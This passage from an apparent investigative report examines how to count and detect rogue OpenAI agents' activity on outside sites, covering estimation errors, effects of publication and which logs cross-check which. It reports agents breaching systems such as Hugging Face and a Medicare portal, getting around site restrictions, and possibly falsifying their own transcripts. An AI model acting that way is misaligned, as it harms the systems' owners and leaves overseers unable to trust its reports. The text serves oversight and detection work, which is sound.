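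The counts of further sites where OpenAI's agents left messages have the same problem. If 15 of Andrew Yoon's 18 sites were also among the 23 that Von Arx's group found, the formula would give a total of about 28, and the two lists together would already contain 26. This estimate would be falsely reassuring because the searches were not statistically independent. The investigators worked separately, but many of them had searched for the same phrases from the German wiki.

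Searching for different kinds of trace can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If one team reads wiki posts and another reads scan reports, and most agents use either a wiki or a scanning service but not both, few sessions will appear in both records. With 5 matches instead of 50, the estimate would be 20,000 instead of 2,000. The teams also need a way to recognise the same session in both records. A wiki post has a username and a scan report has a web address, so the teams could often compare only the topic and the time. If they missed 10 of the 50 real matches, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 2,500.

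The units may not be comparable either, because one agent can write hundreds of posts or submit hundreds of scans. OpenAI also lets agents delegate work to other agents in some of its training and evaluation, so a single task may involve several agents. Until someone groups the 18,000 wiki posts and 30,000 urlquery.net scans into sessions, neither figure should be used in the formula.

### Whether publication makes later activity harder to see

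The Amap and Hugging Face cases suggest that agents sometimes read what people publish about them or their tests. An agent could change its behaviour after reading how outsiders detected other agents, but no public case clearly shows this. Transluce described agents' use of urlquery.net on 23 September, and by 4 October Tencent's agents had left about 2,000 public scans there. Those agents may never have seen Transluce's report, so this is only weak evidence that publication does little harm.

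Developers' responses have a clearer effect. Gândul reports that OpenAI is trying to remove the ChatGPT users' images that reached third parties. This protects the users but also removes evidence. Traces can also disappear without publicity. In early July, OpenAI's repair of an internal system erased a message board before anyone outside the company knew it existed. In late September, the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models. If traces became rarer after that, the most likely explanation would be that fewer agents were running, but outsiders could not easily tell this apart from agents leaving fewer traces.

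The services that agents contact may change too. After the Medicare breach, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to move to the government's better-protected open-data site, according to Information Age. That makes sense for an ageing system, but the agency should save the old server's logs first because they may be the only record of the intrusion besides the developer's. Urlquery.net apparently did not close its public records in response to Transluce, as the Swarmchasers were still reading new scans there in October.

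So far, publication has probably revealed more activity than it has hidden. It gave other investigators phrases and targets to search for, and the number of known incidents rose sharply in September, although most of those incidents occurred in May and June. A chart by discovery date would show a surge caused mainly by more intensive searching. Researchers studying trends should date incidents by when they occurred and repeat the same search on the same records at regular intervals.

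### Which records correct which errors

| Position | Error it is prone to | What would help correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Reader of public traces | Missing private activity; misjudging whether a request worked | The contacted system's server logs |
| Owner of a contacted system | Taking an intrusion for normal traffic, or many agents for a few | Times, addresses and agent counts from the developer |
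| Evaluator running a test | Overlooking faults in its own instructions and settings | Review by someone who did not design the test |
| Investigator admitted by the developer | Relying on dates and records that the developer chose | Public traces from outside the agreed dates |

Using OpenAI's transcripts, METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Server logs alone may not reveal how many agents were involved, because many agents can send requests through the same machine. Public traces revealed activity on the German wiki that fell outside the dates covered by the inside investigation.

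Evaluators have complete records of their own runs, so their errors are more likely to come from the test itself, as with AISI's faulty prompt in July. Reading more transcripts from a badly designed test would not show how the agents would behave in a sound one. An outside reviewer could spot the fault, and a rerun with corrected instructions would show how much it had affected the results.

The most useful records to compare are a system owner's logs and a developer's transcripts, because neither side controls the other's record. The logs can show whether a request worked, even if the agent falsified its transcript, and the transcript can show why the agent made the request. The owner also knows whether the data was meant to be open. OpenAI could not determine this for the Victorian health system and said the answer depended on the agency's access policies.

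Adding a second observer helps less when it sees the same data as the first. Two teams reading urlquery.net's public scans will both miss the private ones, and two investigators inside a developer will both miss anything missing from its transcripts.

Owners could also help measure how much a developer's own review misses. According to Zahn, OpenAI uses three rounds of AI review to narrow the results of a broad search before human investigators look at each case. If, for illustration, the search and each round of AI review kept 90% of the real incidents, only about 66% would reach a person. An affected organisation could draw a random sample of hostile requests from its logs and ask OpenAI how many its review had already found, much as METR sampled messages to test its set of transcripts. The result would apply only to requests that the organisation could recognise as hostile, and the Services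 Australia and Indian cases show that owners can miss intrusions entirely.

### Whether outsiders count too much

Outside researchers may also overstate harm by treating failed or trivial requests as attacks. Very few of the 30,000 scans in Transluce's study were hacking attempts. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* counts seven probes at the University of New Mexico, where the agents were looking for a photograph, and 12 at Data USA, where they wanted education data. Those 19 probes are equal to less than 0.1% of the number of scans. Cable and colleagues themselves call the activity minor.

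Headlines often omit that caution. According to Slashdot's headline, an agent tried to breach a government site in May, but the targets Transluce identified that month were a university library and Data USA, a joint project of Deloitte, Datawheel and an MIT group. Gândul's headline says OpenAI's agents broke into US government sites, but the article reports the company's claim that the government data they accessed was public.

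The figure of more than 100 notified organisations can be misread in the same way. OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and Zahn reports that OpenAI prefers to notify when in doubt. One of OpenAI's categories is "agent spam", which covers posts on other people's websites. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that a notice does not mean that an agent accessed private information or compromised a system. It expects some recipients to conclude that the data was public all along.

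OpenAI told Bloomberg that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research (Metz, Stone and Bleiberg, *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is probably true of agents whose job was to look up statistics. It is also a weak defence, because a small share of billions of runs can be a large number, and the Medicare breach would be serious however many other agents had behaved well.

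Failed probes are good evidence of what an agent will try, since success depends largely on the target's defences, but they are poor evidence of harm. Ordinary requests can also do damage if agents send enough of them to slow a site down. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* relays Reuters's finding that the agents' conduct on the additional message sites did not amount to hacking but did show them getting around restrictions.

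Researchers can avoid much of the overcounting by reporting episodes as well as requests. An episode could include all the attempts on one target for one task, and record whether the agents got in and whether they reached private data. Transluce's September study would then contain three episodes with no known access to private data, whatever the number of scans.

The episodes that outside monitoring misses may be more harmful than those it detects. An agent that keeps trying after it fails leaves more traces, while one that gets in at the first attempt may leave only a single request. Public records could therefore overrepresent failed attempts, even if researchers classify every episode correctly.
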